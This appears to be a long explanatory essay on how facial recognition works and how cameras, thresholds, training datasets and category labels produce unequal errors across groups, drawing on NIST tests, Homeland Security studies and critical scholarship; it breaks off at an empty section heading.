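# The politics of facial recognition: how cameras, training sets, categories and thresholds decide whose faces count

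## How facial recognition works and why critics call it political

Facial recognition is software that compares images of faces to estimate whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, airports use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to identify people in security camera footage. The software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are, and whoever runs it decides what to do with the result.

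Woodrow Bledsoe, Charles Bisson and Helen Chan Wolf began work on facial recognition in the mid-1960s at Panoramic Research, a company in California. Taylor (2024), in *FRT in ‘Bloom’*, describes how they traced the features of police mugshots by hand with a stylus so that a computer could compare the distances between eyes, nose and mouth. Takeo Kanade automated the measuring in his 1973 doctoral thesis. At the 2001 Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, a trial system compared faces in the crowd with police mugshots. The big jump in accuracy came after 2014, when Facebook researchers trained a neural network (a program that learns its own rules from examples) on photographs of 4,030 people, and most suppliers then switched to the same method. By 2023 the leading programs could search 12 million mugshots and return the right entry 99.9 percent of the time, according to the National Academies' *Facial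 Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the main US scientific academies. That figure is for posed photographs taken to a standard, and accuracy drops sharply with worse pictures.

Critics have called facial recognition political since at least 2004, when it worked far less well. Besides pointing to its use by governments, they argue that choices in the software, and in the places where people install it, favour some people over others, and that few outsiders can see those choices.

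### Three tasks under one name

Verification checks whether two images show the same person. A phone does this when it compares the face in front of it with the one its owner stored. Identification checks whether a face appears in a database by comparing one image with thousands or millions. Facial analysis assigns the face in a single image to a category, such as male or female, an age band, or "happy", without trying to establish who the person is.

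Public debate often confuses facial recognition with software that classifies faces, for example by gender. The best-known example involves *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested commercial programs that label a face male or female and found the most errors on women with dark skin. In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Pangelinan, Krishnapriya, Albiero and colleagues (2023) complain that the press generally failed to distinguish this task from recognition. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests facial recognition software, make the same complaint in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They note that people widely cited two studies of gender classification as evidence against recognition programs that neither study had examined.

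Gender classifiers and recognition programs work differently. The developer of a gender classifier chooses the categories in advance, and the program assigns each face to one of them. A recognition program instead learns a general way of describing faces, then applies it to people who were not in its training data. The National Academies suggest that people still confuse the two because both use neural networks trained on labelled faces.

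The correction is fair, but it doesn't show that facial recognition is unbiased. A bad result for gender classifiers is not evidence for or against bias in a passport gate. When Grother and colleagues tested recognition software itself, they found that error rates differed between demographic groups in most of the programs.

### One CCTV still, step by step

Suppose a camera in a shop records a robbery, and a detective takes one frame from the footage to search against a database of mugshots. The frame is the probe image and the mugshots are the reference database. Police call a search of this sort, made after the event, retrospective facial recognition. (In live facial recognition, cameras check passers-by as they walk past against a watchlist, a database of people the operator wants to find.)

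**Capture.** The people who install security cameras choose the model, its position and how much to compress the video, probably without considering facial recognition. A phone focuses on a face and exposes for it, but almost all security cameras record a scene without adjusting for the faces in it. The National Academies illustrate the effect of image quality with the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Facial recognition failed to identify the bombers at the time, although government databases held their photographs. When the search was repeated with recent software, ten programs ranked one of the bombers first out of 12 million people from a single frame, even though it was blurred and his chin was hidden. Every program failed on another frame of the same man, which was blurrier, shadowed and shot from above.

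**Detection.** The software then finds the face by marking the regions of the picture that resemble the faces in its training data. This step determines what counts as a face. The National Academies give the example that a detector could fail on a person with no hair whose eyebrows are close to their skin colour. If the detector misses a face, the software does not go on to compare it.

**Alignment.** Next the software rotates, scales and crops the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in fixed positions. The developer chooses the standard pose and the size of the resulting image. The image is usually small, often 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show pores or hairs and often loses small scars and moles. Human examiners use these details to rule out suspects.

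**Embedding.** A neural network converts the small square into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (Da Hora, 2026) describes a typical modern system that reduces about two million pixel values in the original scene to 12,544 pixels in the aligned face and then to 512 numbers. The developer trains the network on labelled photographs, adjusting it until photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. The choice of these photographs, called the training set, therefore determines which differences between faces the network registers and which it ignores.

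**Comparison.** The program compares the embedding of the robber's face with each embedding in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. This score is not a probability, though people tend to read it as one. Developers choose their own scales, such as 0 to 1, 2 to 3 or 0 to 19,000, and no standard defines what any value means. A low score can result from comparing two different people or from a bad photograph.

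The threshold is the score above which the system reports a match. The system's owner sets it, often on the vendor's recommendation. Da Hora, who wants the technology abolished, describes the threshold as a policy about which errors are acceptable and for whom. The National Academies similarly write that the right setting depends heavily on how harmful false matches are compared with missed matches.

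**Human review.** Police searches like the detective's, though, usually have no threshold. They normally return a fixed number of the most similar faces, say fifty, in order of score, even if the robber is not in the database. Agency policy sets the number. A reviewer, who may have no training in comparing faces and may be in a hurry, then decides whether any of the fifty is the man in the frame.

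### Who pays for a mistake

A false positive is a reported match between images of two different people. A false negative is a failure to match two images of the same person. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Better software reduces both, but the owner of a system still chooses the balance between them.

On a phone, neither error usually matters much. A false negative locks the owner out for a second, until they try again. A false positive is worse because it lets somebody else in, but the loss falls on the person who chose to use the feature.

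When a border gate compares a traveller with a passport, a false negative delays the traveller, while a false positive harms the state by letting an impostor through on another person's document. Grother and colleagues point out that impostors rarely try some kinds of gate, so almost all the errors there are false negatives. If the same agency also searches each arriving face against a database of people it has deported, the two errors harm the opposite parties. A false positive stops an innocent visitor, who may face an accusation or detention, and a false negative benefits the person the agency was looking for.

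The police search is the harshest case because the person harmed by a false positive took no part in it. Someone whose mugshot resembles a robber's face may learn of the search only when officers arrive. NIST's Patrick Grother, quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, says that being locked out of a phone is "merely an inconvenience", but a false positive in a database search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

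Without a threshold, a search for someone who is not in the database always returns candidates, so the software's false positive rate for such searches is 100 percent. Grother and colleagues conclude that differences between groups in false positives are "immaterial" in this setting, and that the human response is what matters. The rate is indeed the same for every group, but the software still determines which fifty faces the reviewer sees.

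Facial recognition therefore has no single accuracy figure. Its accuracy depends on which type of error is measured, the threshold, the pictures and the people in them, so NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page lists both types of error separately by age, sex and race.

### Politics without a plan

The idea that a device can be political comes from the American theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that technical designs, like laws, can settle who gains and who loses. One of his examples of unintended harm was a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by university researchers in California, which made economic sense only for large growers. Small growers went out of business.

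Introna and Wood (2004), in *Picturing Algorithmic Surveillance*, apply the idea first to the cash machine. Its design assumes a customer who can see and read the screen, reach the keys, and remember and enter a PIN. Most customers can, and the designers were only trying to make withdrawals quicker. But the design shuts out some blind people, some wheelchair users and people with poor memories. The injustice is small while they can go to the counter instead. When the bank closes branches or charges for counter service, it grows into what looks like a deliberate strategy of exclusion, though no one devised it. Introna and Wood expected to find the same pattern in facial recognition, with a slight bias in a device multiplied by the practices around it.

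Introna and Wood thought that facial recognition would be especially hard to catch at this because it is a "silent" technology, as opposed to a "salient" one. The distinction is a matter of degree. A silent technology is embedded in something else, as recognition software can be added to cameras that are already on the wall. It works passively, so the people it scans don't have to do anything. Because it is software, it is easy to move, and it can be adapted to new purposes. By 2004 American casinos were using it against fraudsters, airports were using it to look for terrorists, and the bookseller Borders had proposed and then dropped a scheme to spot shoplifters. Above all it is obscure. Companies own the code and don't publish it, only a handful of experts can interpret the statistics, and even a person who read every line could not be sure that this was the code running. Introna and Wood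 contrast it with a motorway, which planners consult the public about before they build it, and which most informed people have some idea will affect them in particular ways.

Much of this still holds. Twenty years later the National Academies described the technology as "stealthy" and noted that owners can retrofit it to existing cameras. The point about obscurity needs amending, though, because outsiders can now measure what the software does without reading its code. Introna and Wood had to rely on a 2002 government test of ten vendors, which gave only some attention to demographics. By 2019 NIST was testing 189 programs from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs, specifically to look for differences between groups. Those tests don't show which program a given shop or police force has installed, or what threshold it uses. Grother and colleagues tell owners to measure their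 own program on their own images.

In 2004, sellers of facial recognition were promoting it as free of racial and gender bias. The technical specification for FaceIt, a leading product from the company Identix, stated that it "performs equally well on all races and both genders". One security website called the technology "completely oblivious" to race and gender. Even the sociologist Gary Marx, a critic of surveillance, had argued in 1995 that automation might make it possible to eliminate discrimination. His argument had some basis, because studies of CCTV control rooms had found that guards' prejudices influenced whom they chose to follow on screen.

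Introna and Wood had some evidence against the sellers' claim of neutrality, since the 2002 test had found that recognition rates varied with sex and age. Their main objection would stand even if that evidence were weaker. They allow that the claim may be correct "in a certain sense", but object that it describes only the software and ignores how it is used in a control room. They guess that the differences between groups are only perhaps 5 to 10 percentage points, but these can still affect who gets checked. In a real crowd, with poor images, the system will produce many false alarms. Staff may start to ignore it, which makes it useless. (Police in Tampa gave up on theirs because of the false alarms; as far as anyone could establish, it had never identified a wanted person.) Or staff may raise the threshold, so that alarms become rare and people take each one more seriously. Guards will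 then check whichever groups the software picks out slightly more often, and assume that the alarms are justified. Introna and Wood predicted that these groups would include ethnic minorities.

Introna and Wood offer one real case. At Fresno Yosemite International Airport in California, a system was producing about one false positive for every 750 passengers. Soon after its installation it flagged a man who, according to *Discover* magazine, looked "as if he might be from the Middle East". The FBI detained him, and he missed his flight, spent the night in a hotel and left the next day. Introna and Wood suspect that the officers held him in case the system had picked up something they had missed. This is plausible, and they grant that there could be other explanations, but a single magazine anecdote does not "clearly demonstrate" their scenario, as they claim. It dates from just after the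 attacks of September 2001, when officers might well have stopped this man without any alarm. The case does show that a false positive can make an innocent person lose a day, even when a human being is there to check it.

Most of this criticism would no longer apply if the software treated all groups alike and staff handled alarms with care. Da Hora argues that harm would remain even with equal error rates, because it lies in the conversion itself. An institution replaces a person's face with a list of numbers, treats similar lists as belonging to the same person, and gives the person no way to dispute the terms.

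An obvious reply is that the same conversion can help find missing children and violent criminals. Da Hora accepts that these cases are real, but answers that they serve to justify a permanent system running on whole populations, and that the people who fill the database and set the threshold rarely bear the errors. This is a strong argument against many actual deployments but a weaker one for abolition, because a law could change who fills the database and who sets the threshold.

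## Cameras and lighting: whose face is recorded well

### The police portrait

Mugshots still follow a format that Alphonse Bertillon, an official of the Paris police, devised in the 1880s. He wanted to recognise repeat offenders who gave false names. The police had collected more than 100,000 photographs in ten years, but had no practical way to find one face among them. Officers once spent more than a week going through the pictures one by one for a man who was particularly easy to identify.

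Allan Sekula explains in *The Body and the Archive* (1986) how Bertillon organized police records so that clerks could find repeat offenders. Officers took eleven measurements of each prisoner's body, and Bertillon calculated that the chance of two people sharing all eleven was about one in four million. The measurements went on a card with notes on distinguishing marks and two photographs, one from the front and one in profile. Clerks filed the card by whether the first measurement was below average, average or above average, then by the second, and so on. Eight such splits would make 6,561 groups, with about fifteen cards in each if 100,000 cards were spread evenly. In Bertillon's cabinets the smallest groups held about a dozen, few enough for a clerk to check by eye. Between 1883 and 1893 the police identified 4,564 repeat offenders this way.

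Bertillon also standardised the photographs, insisting on one focal length, a fixed distance and even lighting. He wanted the profile because the outline of a head stays the same whatever the expression, and the front view because detectives had to recognise people in the street. British police still follow a similar rule, set out in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), that photographs should show the whole head, square to the camera, in diffuse light without shadows, against a plain grey background.

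Sekula argues that nineteenth-century portraits both honoured respectable people and helped the authorities to control the rest, and that each kind of picture depended on the other for its meaning. Mathew Brady, who made his name photographing famous Americans, also photographed prison inmates for an 1846 book on crime, which ended by contrasting their heads with those of people of "superior intellect". Sekula concludes that every portrait implicitly had a place in a social ranking. The Paris police had struggled to use photographs alone until Bertillon added measurements, statistics and clerks, so for Sekula the central object in the system is "not the camera but the filing cabinet".

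The point about the cabinet is convincing, and Bertillon's complaints support it. The claim about every portrait is harder to test, because most family photographs never entered a police file. That claim has become more plausible since companies and researchers began collecting snapshots from the internet. In *Portraiture, Surveillance, and the Continuity Aesthetic of Blur*, Stefka Hristova gives the example of two computer scientists who in 2019 defined "selfie" to include pictures a kiosk takes of the person in front of it.

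Hristova also argues that Bertillon's system was rooted in racial hierarchy, citing a book in which he compared the skulls of southern Africans unfavourably with those of Parisians. The book is damning about Bertillon, but it doesn't show that the police cards ranked anyone by race. He sorted the cards by body measurements to identify individuals, and he professed no theory of a criminal type, unlike the English eugenicist Francis Galton, who blended portraits to find one.

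In Bertillon's system, officers searched by body measurements and used the photograph only to confirm the result. A poor picture could spoil that last step, but the measurements still led the clerk to the right drawer. Facial recognition software takes its measurements from the photograph, so it can't use any detail that the camera failed to record.

### One exposure, two faces

A camera records a face by collecting the light that bounces off it, and dark skin reflects less light than pale skin. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) reports colour-meter measurements of the faces of more than 1,000 volunteers, made for the US Department of Homeland Security. Lightness ranged from 23 to 66 on a scale where 0 is black and 100 is white. Because the scale follows human perception, the physical difference is larger than these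 numbers suggest. The darkest face reflected about 4 percent of the light that fell on it and the palest about 35 percent, roughly nine times as much.

Each pixel on the camera's sensor turns light into electrons and can hold only a limited number of them. Light also arrives irregularly, so the count typically varies by about the square root of its average. A pixel that collects 100 electrons on average will typically be off by about 10, and one that collects 10,000 by about 100. Photographers call this variation noise. It matters more in dark areas, where it is large compared with the signal.

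The camera then sets the exposure, which is how much light it collects. Automatic exposure typically pushes the average brightness of a picture towards mid-grey, the tone of a surface that reflects 18 percent of the light. This works for an average scene. If a white wall fills most of the frame, the camera cuts the exposure until the wall comes out grey, which also darkens everything in front of it.

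Suppose each pixel can hold up to 10,000 electrons, and the camera is set so that a mid-grey surface produces 1,800. A person stands in front of a wall that fills most of the picture, and the same light falls on both. A crease beside the person's mouth reflects a tenth less light than the skin around it. The software can use the crease only if the resulting difference in signal is larger than the noise.

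| Wall (light reflected) | Dark face: electrons per pixel | Crease against noise | Pale face: electrons per pixel | Crease against noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey (18%) | 400 | 40 against 20 | 3,500 | 350 against 59 |
| White (72%) | 100 | 10 against 10 | 875 | 88 against 30 |
| Black (4.5%) | 1,600 | 160 against 40 | 10,000 (full) | lost |

In front of a grey wall, the camera records the creases on both the pale face and the dark one, though the crease on the dark face is much fainter. In front of a white wall, the camera cuts the exposure to a quarter, and the crease on the dark face is lost in the noise while the one on the pale face stays visible. Brightening the picture afterwards doesn't help, because it brightens the noise as well. In front of a black wall, the camera quadruples the exposure. This suits the dark face, but recording the pale face would take 14,000 electrons per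 pixel. Each pixel can hold only 10,000, so the skin turns flat white.

Phones and other good cameras reduce the problem by combining several exposures, averaging neighbouring pixels or measuring the light on the face instead of the whole scene, but most security cameras don't.

### Shirley cards

Colour film had a related problem, the best-known case of a photographic standard built around white skin. Lorna Roth, a communication scholar, describes it in *A Matter of Skin* (2016), an essay for the Brazilian magazine ZUM. Kodak supplied photo printers to laboratories with a reference picture of a light-skinned woman in high-contrast clothes, often labelled "normal". Technicians printed the matching negative and adjusted the machine until her skin looked right. They called the picture a Shirley card. The design podcast 99% Invisible, in *Shirley Cards*, identifies the first model as Shirley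 Page, a Kodak employee, and later models were also called Shirley.

When a printer is adjusted for one skin tone, other tones may print badly. The card used to adjust printers was only part of the problem, because Kodak had also designed its film to favour lighter skin. In the 1950s the company took school photographs in Rochester, New York, where it had its headquarters. When dark-skinned and light-skinned children sat together, the dark faces lost their features and the pale ones were over-exposed. Photographers could get good results by photographing each child separately and compensating for skin tone.

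Kodak discussed complaints from parents, but the executives whom Roth interviewed said that commercial customers prompted it in the 1960s and 1970s to widen the range of browns its film could record. A chocolate company wanted its advertisements to show the difference between milk and dark chocolate, and furniture makers wanted customers to be able to tell one wood from another. Kodak also wanted to sell more film in Japan and other countries. In the 1990s it promoted a consumer film as able to photograph "a dark horse in low light", which Roth suspects was a discreet way of saying that it suited dark skin. Reference cards with Black, Asian and white women followed in 1996 and 1997, and laboratories were slow to adopt them.

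The chocolate story depends on executives' memories, and it is convenient for a company that would rather not discuss race. But it isn't especially flattering, since it means the company responded faster to problems photographing chocolate than to problems photographing children. Roth thinks the engineers gave little thought to who would be in the pictures, and she doesn't think they were deliberately racist.

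Engineers calibrate digital cameras against reference colours. Vemury and Sirotin compared the usual charts with the skin they had measured. The skin-like patches on the classic chart run from 36 to 65 in lightness, so they include a near match for the palest volunteer, at 66, but nothing close to the darkest, at 23. Calibration also varies considerably in practice. Biometric Update describes pictures of one person, taken on the same day in the same light by different devices, in which the lightness of the skin ranged from 30 to 71, about as wide a range as among all the volunteers.

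### Measuring the effect

Poor pictures mainly cause false negatives, because two images of the same person stop looking alike. NIST names two ways bad photography can produce a demographic differential, a difference in error rate between groups. One is poor exposure, with too little light on dark skin or too much on fair skin. The other is failing to adjust the camera for very tall or very short people, so that it photographs their faces from below or above.

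In 2019, Grother and colleagues tested facial recognition programs on both good and bad pictures. On US mugshots, which police take with equipment designed to work across races, the programs had their lowest false negative rates on Black and white faces and higher rates on Asian and American Indian faces. On border photographs, which often fall short of the standard, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had more false negatives than others. Grother and colleagues attribute the change to image quality. They are probably right, but the two collections also contain different people, and one records race while the other records country of birth.

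Homeland Security's researchers had tighter control, because they brought volunteers to a test site and measured their skin. In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) analysed eleven commercial camera systems from a 2018 trial. All the pictures went to the same matching program, so differences between the systems had to come from how they took the pictures. Summarising the results later, Sirotin (2021), one of the team, wrote that two images of the same person got a higher similarity score the lighter the person's face was. Skin lightness predicted the score better than race did, and the size of the effect depended on the camera system.

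Later trials produced similar results. Vemury and Sirotin found that skin tone affected the performance of 85 of the 158 combinations of camera and matching program the department had tested. The best systems identified more than 98 percent of people in every group, while the worst had a gap of 10 percent between skin tones. Scores varied with skin tone among volunteers who identified as Black but not among those who identified as white, as one would expect if the cameras were losing detail at the dark end of the range. Sirotin told ID Tech Wire that the amount of light skin reflects into the camera is "fundamentally" a physics problem.

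A more recent study by the same group shows that software matters as well as physics. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, tested two kiosks that were about to go into wider use for processing travellers. The first kiosk failed to get a usable picture of 2 of the 624 volunteers, and the second failed with 44. The second kiosk used an old, free program to find the face in the picture. When the researchers ran the same program on the first kiosk's photographs, it missed about 8 percent of the faces. Allowing for glasses and head coverings, they estimated that it would miss 0.28 percent of people with the lightest skin in the sample and 24 percent (with a standard error of 8 points) of people with the darkest. A newer neural network found every face in the same photographs.

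The pictures therefore held enough information to find the darkest faces, but the old program couldn't use it. Better lighting might have hidden this fault from a developer testing the program, which missed only 0.32 percent of faces in carefully posed photographs of the same volunteers. Height affected another free detector most. It missed an estimated 23 percent of the tallest people and almost none of the shortest, which fits NIST's warning about camera angles.

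Lighting also affects software that checks whether a selfie shows a live person rather than a printed photograph or a mask. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026), Howard, Plesh and colleagues tested nine such commercial products with 634 volunteers and three models of phone. In office light, seven of the nine kept wrongful rejections below 3 percent on every phone. In near darkness only one did, and the odds of a wrongful rejection rose about fourfold. Results also varied by phone. In the dark, one product rejected 66 percent of genuine users on an iPhone 14 and 4 percent on a Samsung Galaxy S22. The statistical model estimates the effect of lighting but not of skin tone, so it can't be used to tell whether darker-skinned users were wrongly rejected more often.

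Dark skin isn't always at a disadvantage. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) studied mugshots of Black and white women and found that two pictures of the same white woman tended to get lower match scores than two pictures of the same Black woman. Many of the white women's photographs were over-exposed. Among those whose brightness values had a single peak, 40 percent had at least a quarter of the skin close to pure white. When the researchers selected pairs of photographs with similar or better-balanced brightness, the gap between the two groups' scores narrowed by as much as 58 percent, depending on the method, and both groups' scores rose. Because the researchers selected from existing photographs, the better pairs may also have differed in other ways. Even so, brightness seems to explain a large part of the gap, though not all of it.

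*Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) reports that under-exposure harmed recognition about equally for lighter and darker skin, while over-exposure did more harm to darker skin. The rule that dark skin suffers from too little light and pale skin from too much is therefore also too simple. The finding fits poorly with the mugshot results. Matching software responds to the whole face, including the contrast between skin, eyes and shadows, so we can't predict which group will lose the most accuracy by calculating how a single pixel records light.

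### Is the template white?

Joseph Pugliese, an Australian cultural theorist, argued in the 2000s that these failures reflect more than poor engineering. He wrote that makers of biometric equipment (devices that identify people by their bodies) calibrate it to white bodies and then treat the result as universal. In his view, whiteness is an unstated template, and the equipment records people who differ from it as failures of capture, as if the fault were in their skin.

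Simone Browne, a scholar of Black studies in the United States, argues in *Dark Matters* (2015) that designers take a white or light-skinned person as the standard user, so biometric technology works best for people close to that standard. She calls this assumption "prototypical whiteness". Her book also places biometrics in a longer history of watching Black people, and she doesn't conclude that the remedy is simply to record them better. Eighteenth-century New York laws, for example, required enslaved people to carry a lantern if they went out after dark without a white companion, which made them visible to the people who controlled them. Similarly, a camera that records dark skin well can make a Black passer-by easier to match to a watchlist, though it can also spare a traveller a delay at a passport gate.

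Shirley cards, colour charts that stop short of the darkest skin, and a face detector that might miss a quarter of the darkest-skinned travellers all match the pattern that Browne and Pugliese describe, which gives their argument considerable support. The pattern isn't fixed, though, since Black faces had some of the lowest false negative rates in mugshots taken with a photographic setup designed for all races, and careless exposure can wash out white faces.

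False positives are harder to fix with better cameras. According to NIST, they vary between groups even in pristine photographs, and by much more than false negatives do. In earlier work, Pangelinan and colleagues found that two photographs of different people were more likely to match falsely if both were over-exposed or both under-exposed. But when Krishnapriya K. S, Vangara and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, kept only the pictures that met the passport standard, this mainly reduced the number of low scores between images of the same person and did much less to separate images of different people.

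So prototypical whiteness can't be only a matter of light. It could still describe false positives if the prototype comes from the faces the software learned from, and NIST names under-representation in the training photographs as one possible cause of these errors. In that case the prototype need not be white. In Grother and colleagues' tests, most programs confused East Asian faces with each other far more often than eastern European ones, but several programs from Chinese developers did the reverse.

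## Training sets: whose photographs teach the system

To train a recognition program, a developer needs photographs of thousands of people, with several of each person, labelled by identity. Most people don't have a dozen named photographs in a place where a researcher can collect them. Those who do are mostly volunteers who have sat for a camera, public figures, people who post pictures online, and people the police have arrested more than once. Datasets draw on different groups, which affects whose faces the software learns to tell apart.

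### From volunteers to the web

In the early 1990s, researchers had to recruit people to photograph. The US Department of Defense and NIST spent $6.5 million on FERET (Face Recognition Technology), the first large collection of face photographs open to universities and companies. Photographers took 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people in 15 sessions between 1993 and 1996.

*About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) surveys 133 face datasets from 1976 to 2019, which together hold 145 million images. It finds that the early datasets were made with considerable attention to consent. NIST's report on its 2000 test of commercial products, for instance, records that the subjects were unpaid, knew what the pictures were for and had agreed to take part. Some laboratories sent their images out on hard drives, which limited the number of copies. Volunteers tend to be people who live near the laboratory, but many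 early researchers acknowledged this and described whom they had left out.

Programs that worked on posed pictures did badly on ordinary ones. In 2007 researchers at the University of Massachusetts released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people collected from the web, mainly from news sites. According to its home page, the only condition for including a face was that one particular face detector could find it, so the set excluded anyone the detector missed.

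Training neural networks then required far more pictures. Facebook trained its 2014 network on about four million photographs from its users' profiles. Researchers without access to a social network's photographs collected theirs from other people's websites. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, released in 2016, held about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people. MegaFace, from the University of Washington, drew on the photo-sharing site Flickr, where most of the faces belong to private individuals. Raji and Fried calculate that the average dataset held about 2,000 images before 1996 and 2.6 million after 2014.

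Of the 17.7 million people in the survey, 14.4 million are in a single NIST collection of government photographs, which NIST uses to test programs and doesn't release for training. The scraped sets contain fewer people but have far more influence on what the software learns.

### What happened to consent

Raji and Fried acknowledge that scraping was cheap and brought in a greater variety of people, poses and lighting than any photo session could. But researchers could not ask a million strangers for permission, and most stopped trying. To add more young faces to Labeled Faces in the Wild, one team searched Google Images for words such as "baby" and "teenager" and used the results without asking any parents. Other teams took pictures from cameras in public places, including a San Francisco café and the campus of Duke University.

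Researchers often defended scraping by pointing to Creative Commons licences, which let photographers allow others to reuse their pictures. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, rightly objects that these licences deal with copyright, not consent. The photographer grants the licence, and a guest photographed at a wedding has no say in what the photographer does with the picture afterwards.

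Despite the word "celebrity" in its name, Microsoft's dataset included journalists, academics and activists, among them Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and Laura Poitras, whose films often deal with surveillance. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) notes that Microsoft had limited the set to non-commercial research. Microsoft withdrew it in June 2019, after the artist Adam Harvey and the researcher Jules LaPlace had investigated it and the *Financial Times* had followed up. A spokesperson said that the research challenge was over.

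Many people had copies of MS-Celeb-1M by the time Microsoft withdrew it. *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a racially balanced dataset, BUPT-Balancedface, built from pictures in MS-Celeb-1M. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) used that dataset for training. So researchers are using some of the photographs Microsoft withdrew to make face recognition fairer, still without the consent of the people in them.

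### Fame, the press and arrest

According to its own home page, Labeled Faces in the Wild has relatively few women, very few children and hardly anyone over 80, and many ethnic groups barely appear or don't appear at all. *SynthFaces* (2026) used a program to estimate the race of each face in five standard test sets, including this one, and found that between 63 and 88 percent of the image pairs were white. The program's estimates may contain errors, but the skew is too large for errors to explain. *Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru, found a similar imbalance in skin tone in two other test sets, where lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent and 86.2 percent.

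Labeled Faces in the Wild excluded people without anyone intending it, because it included only those whose picture a news photographer had taken and an editor had published with a name. George W. Bush has the most pictures. The makers' list of known labelling errors mentions the Turkish politician Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the racing driver Michael Schumacher and the actor Debra Messing. The people whom the international press repeatedly photographed in the early 2000s were mostly politicians and athletes, and most of those were men.

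Scraping the web for photographs of celebrities has a similar effect. A researcher starts from a list of famous names and searches for pictures of each, so the training set depends on who compiled the list and which parts of the web the search engine covers best. *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* estimates that East Asia and India together supply 8 percent of the faces in commonly used training sets, although they have 44 percent of the world's population.

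Mugshots, like press photographs of celebrities, come with a name and a date, and people arrested more than once have photographs taken a few years apart. NIST released a set of mugshots that came largely from "deceased persons with prior multiple encounters" with the police. US police arrest Black people at a higher rate than white people, so mugshot collections contain a larger share of Black faces than the population does, while press and celebrity sets contain a smaller one. A group can therefore be underrepresented in the data companies use to build consumer products and overrepresented in police data.

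Researchers mostly used Labeled Faces in the Wild for testing, where a skewed collection can hide high error rates for some groups. Suppose that 2 percent of the test pictures show members of one group, and that a program gets 10 percent of those wrong and 1 percent of all the others. Its overall error rate is 1.18 percent. The developer can truthfully report that the program is nearly 99 percent accurate, and may never notice that its error rate is ten times higher for that group. The collection's makers now warn on its home page that they never meant it as a thorough check on commercial products.

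### *Excavating AI*

Critics object to more than the composition of training sets. In September 2019 the scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen opened *Training Humans*, an exhibition of pictures from training sets, at the Fondazione Prada in Milan. In the accompanying essay, *Excavating AI*, they argue that a training set has politics at three levels: the overall classification scheme, the individual categories, and the choice of category for each picture.

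ImageNet is a collection of 14 million pictures that researchers at Princeton and Stanford began in 2009, and it became the standard training material for recognising objects. The ImageNet team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words, found pictures with search engines and paid online workers to check them. Because WordNet contains nouns for people, ImageNet had more than 2,800 categories of people. These included "grandfather" and "cheerleader", but also "loser", "kleptomaniac" and many racist and sexist slurs. A photograph of a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat had the label "snob".

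To show what this could lead to, Crawford and Paglen launched ImageNet Roulette, a website where people could upload a picture of themselves. A network trained only on ImageNet's person categories then labelled the face. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, reported that it called an editor at a technology website a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant". One Black user found that it only ever labelled him by his race.

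Days after the exhibition opened, the ImageNet team announced that it would delete 600,040 of its pictures of people. Ruiz's headline credits the art project, but the timing doesn't really support this. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) say in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that they began reviewing the person categories in September 2018, blocked downloads of the full set in January 2019 and submitted their paper that August. Publicity may have affected when they announced the deletion, but they had already done the work behind it.

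Their review supports much of what Crawford and Paglen say. They judged 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories offensive or potentially offensive. Then they asked online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily each of the other categories (along with some of the doubtful ones) brought a picture to mind. The median was 2.36, and only 219 of 2,394 categories scored above 4. The word "philanthropist" is inoffensive, but nobody can tell from a photograph whether it applies. Even for categories that sound visual, the search engines had returned the most distinctive pictures. Those for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. By March 2021, ImageNet (2021) had removed 2,702 person categories, leaving about 130.

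Crawford and Paglen don't think such deletions can solve the problem. They write that there is "no 'neutral,' 'natural,' or 'apolitical' vantage point" from which to build training data, because somebody always has to choose the categories and decide what each picture means.

This is obviously right for labels like "snob", but it needs more work before it applies to facial recognition, which almost never uses such labels. ImageNet is a dataset for recognising objects, and the yearly contest that made it famous used only three categories of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). ImageNet Roulette was therefore a purpose-built demonstration, not a look inside any product that police or employers were using. Labels in a facial recognition dataset are usually names, or numbers standing for names, and whether two photographs show the same person doesn't depend on who labelled them.

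The argument holds up much better for the choice of people. The team that made BUPT-Balancedface, with about 7,000 people from each of four racial groups, also made BUPT-Globalface, whose racial mix roughly matches the world's population. Either could claim to be the fair one. A company selling passport gates in Portugal might reasonably want a third mix that matches the people who pass through them. Engineers can measure how well each set meets its own target, but no measurement tells them which target to pick. (The four groups are also a choice, and a later section deals with how people end up in them.)

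### The reply from a dataset's maker

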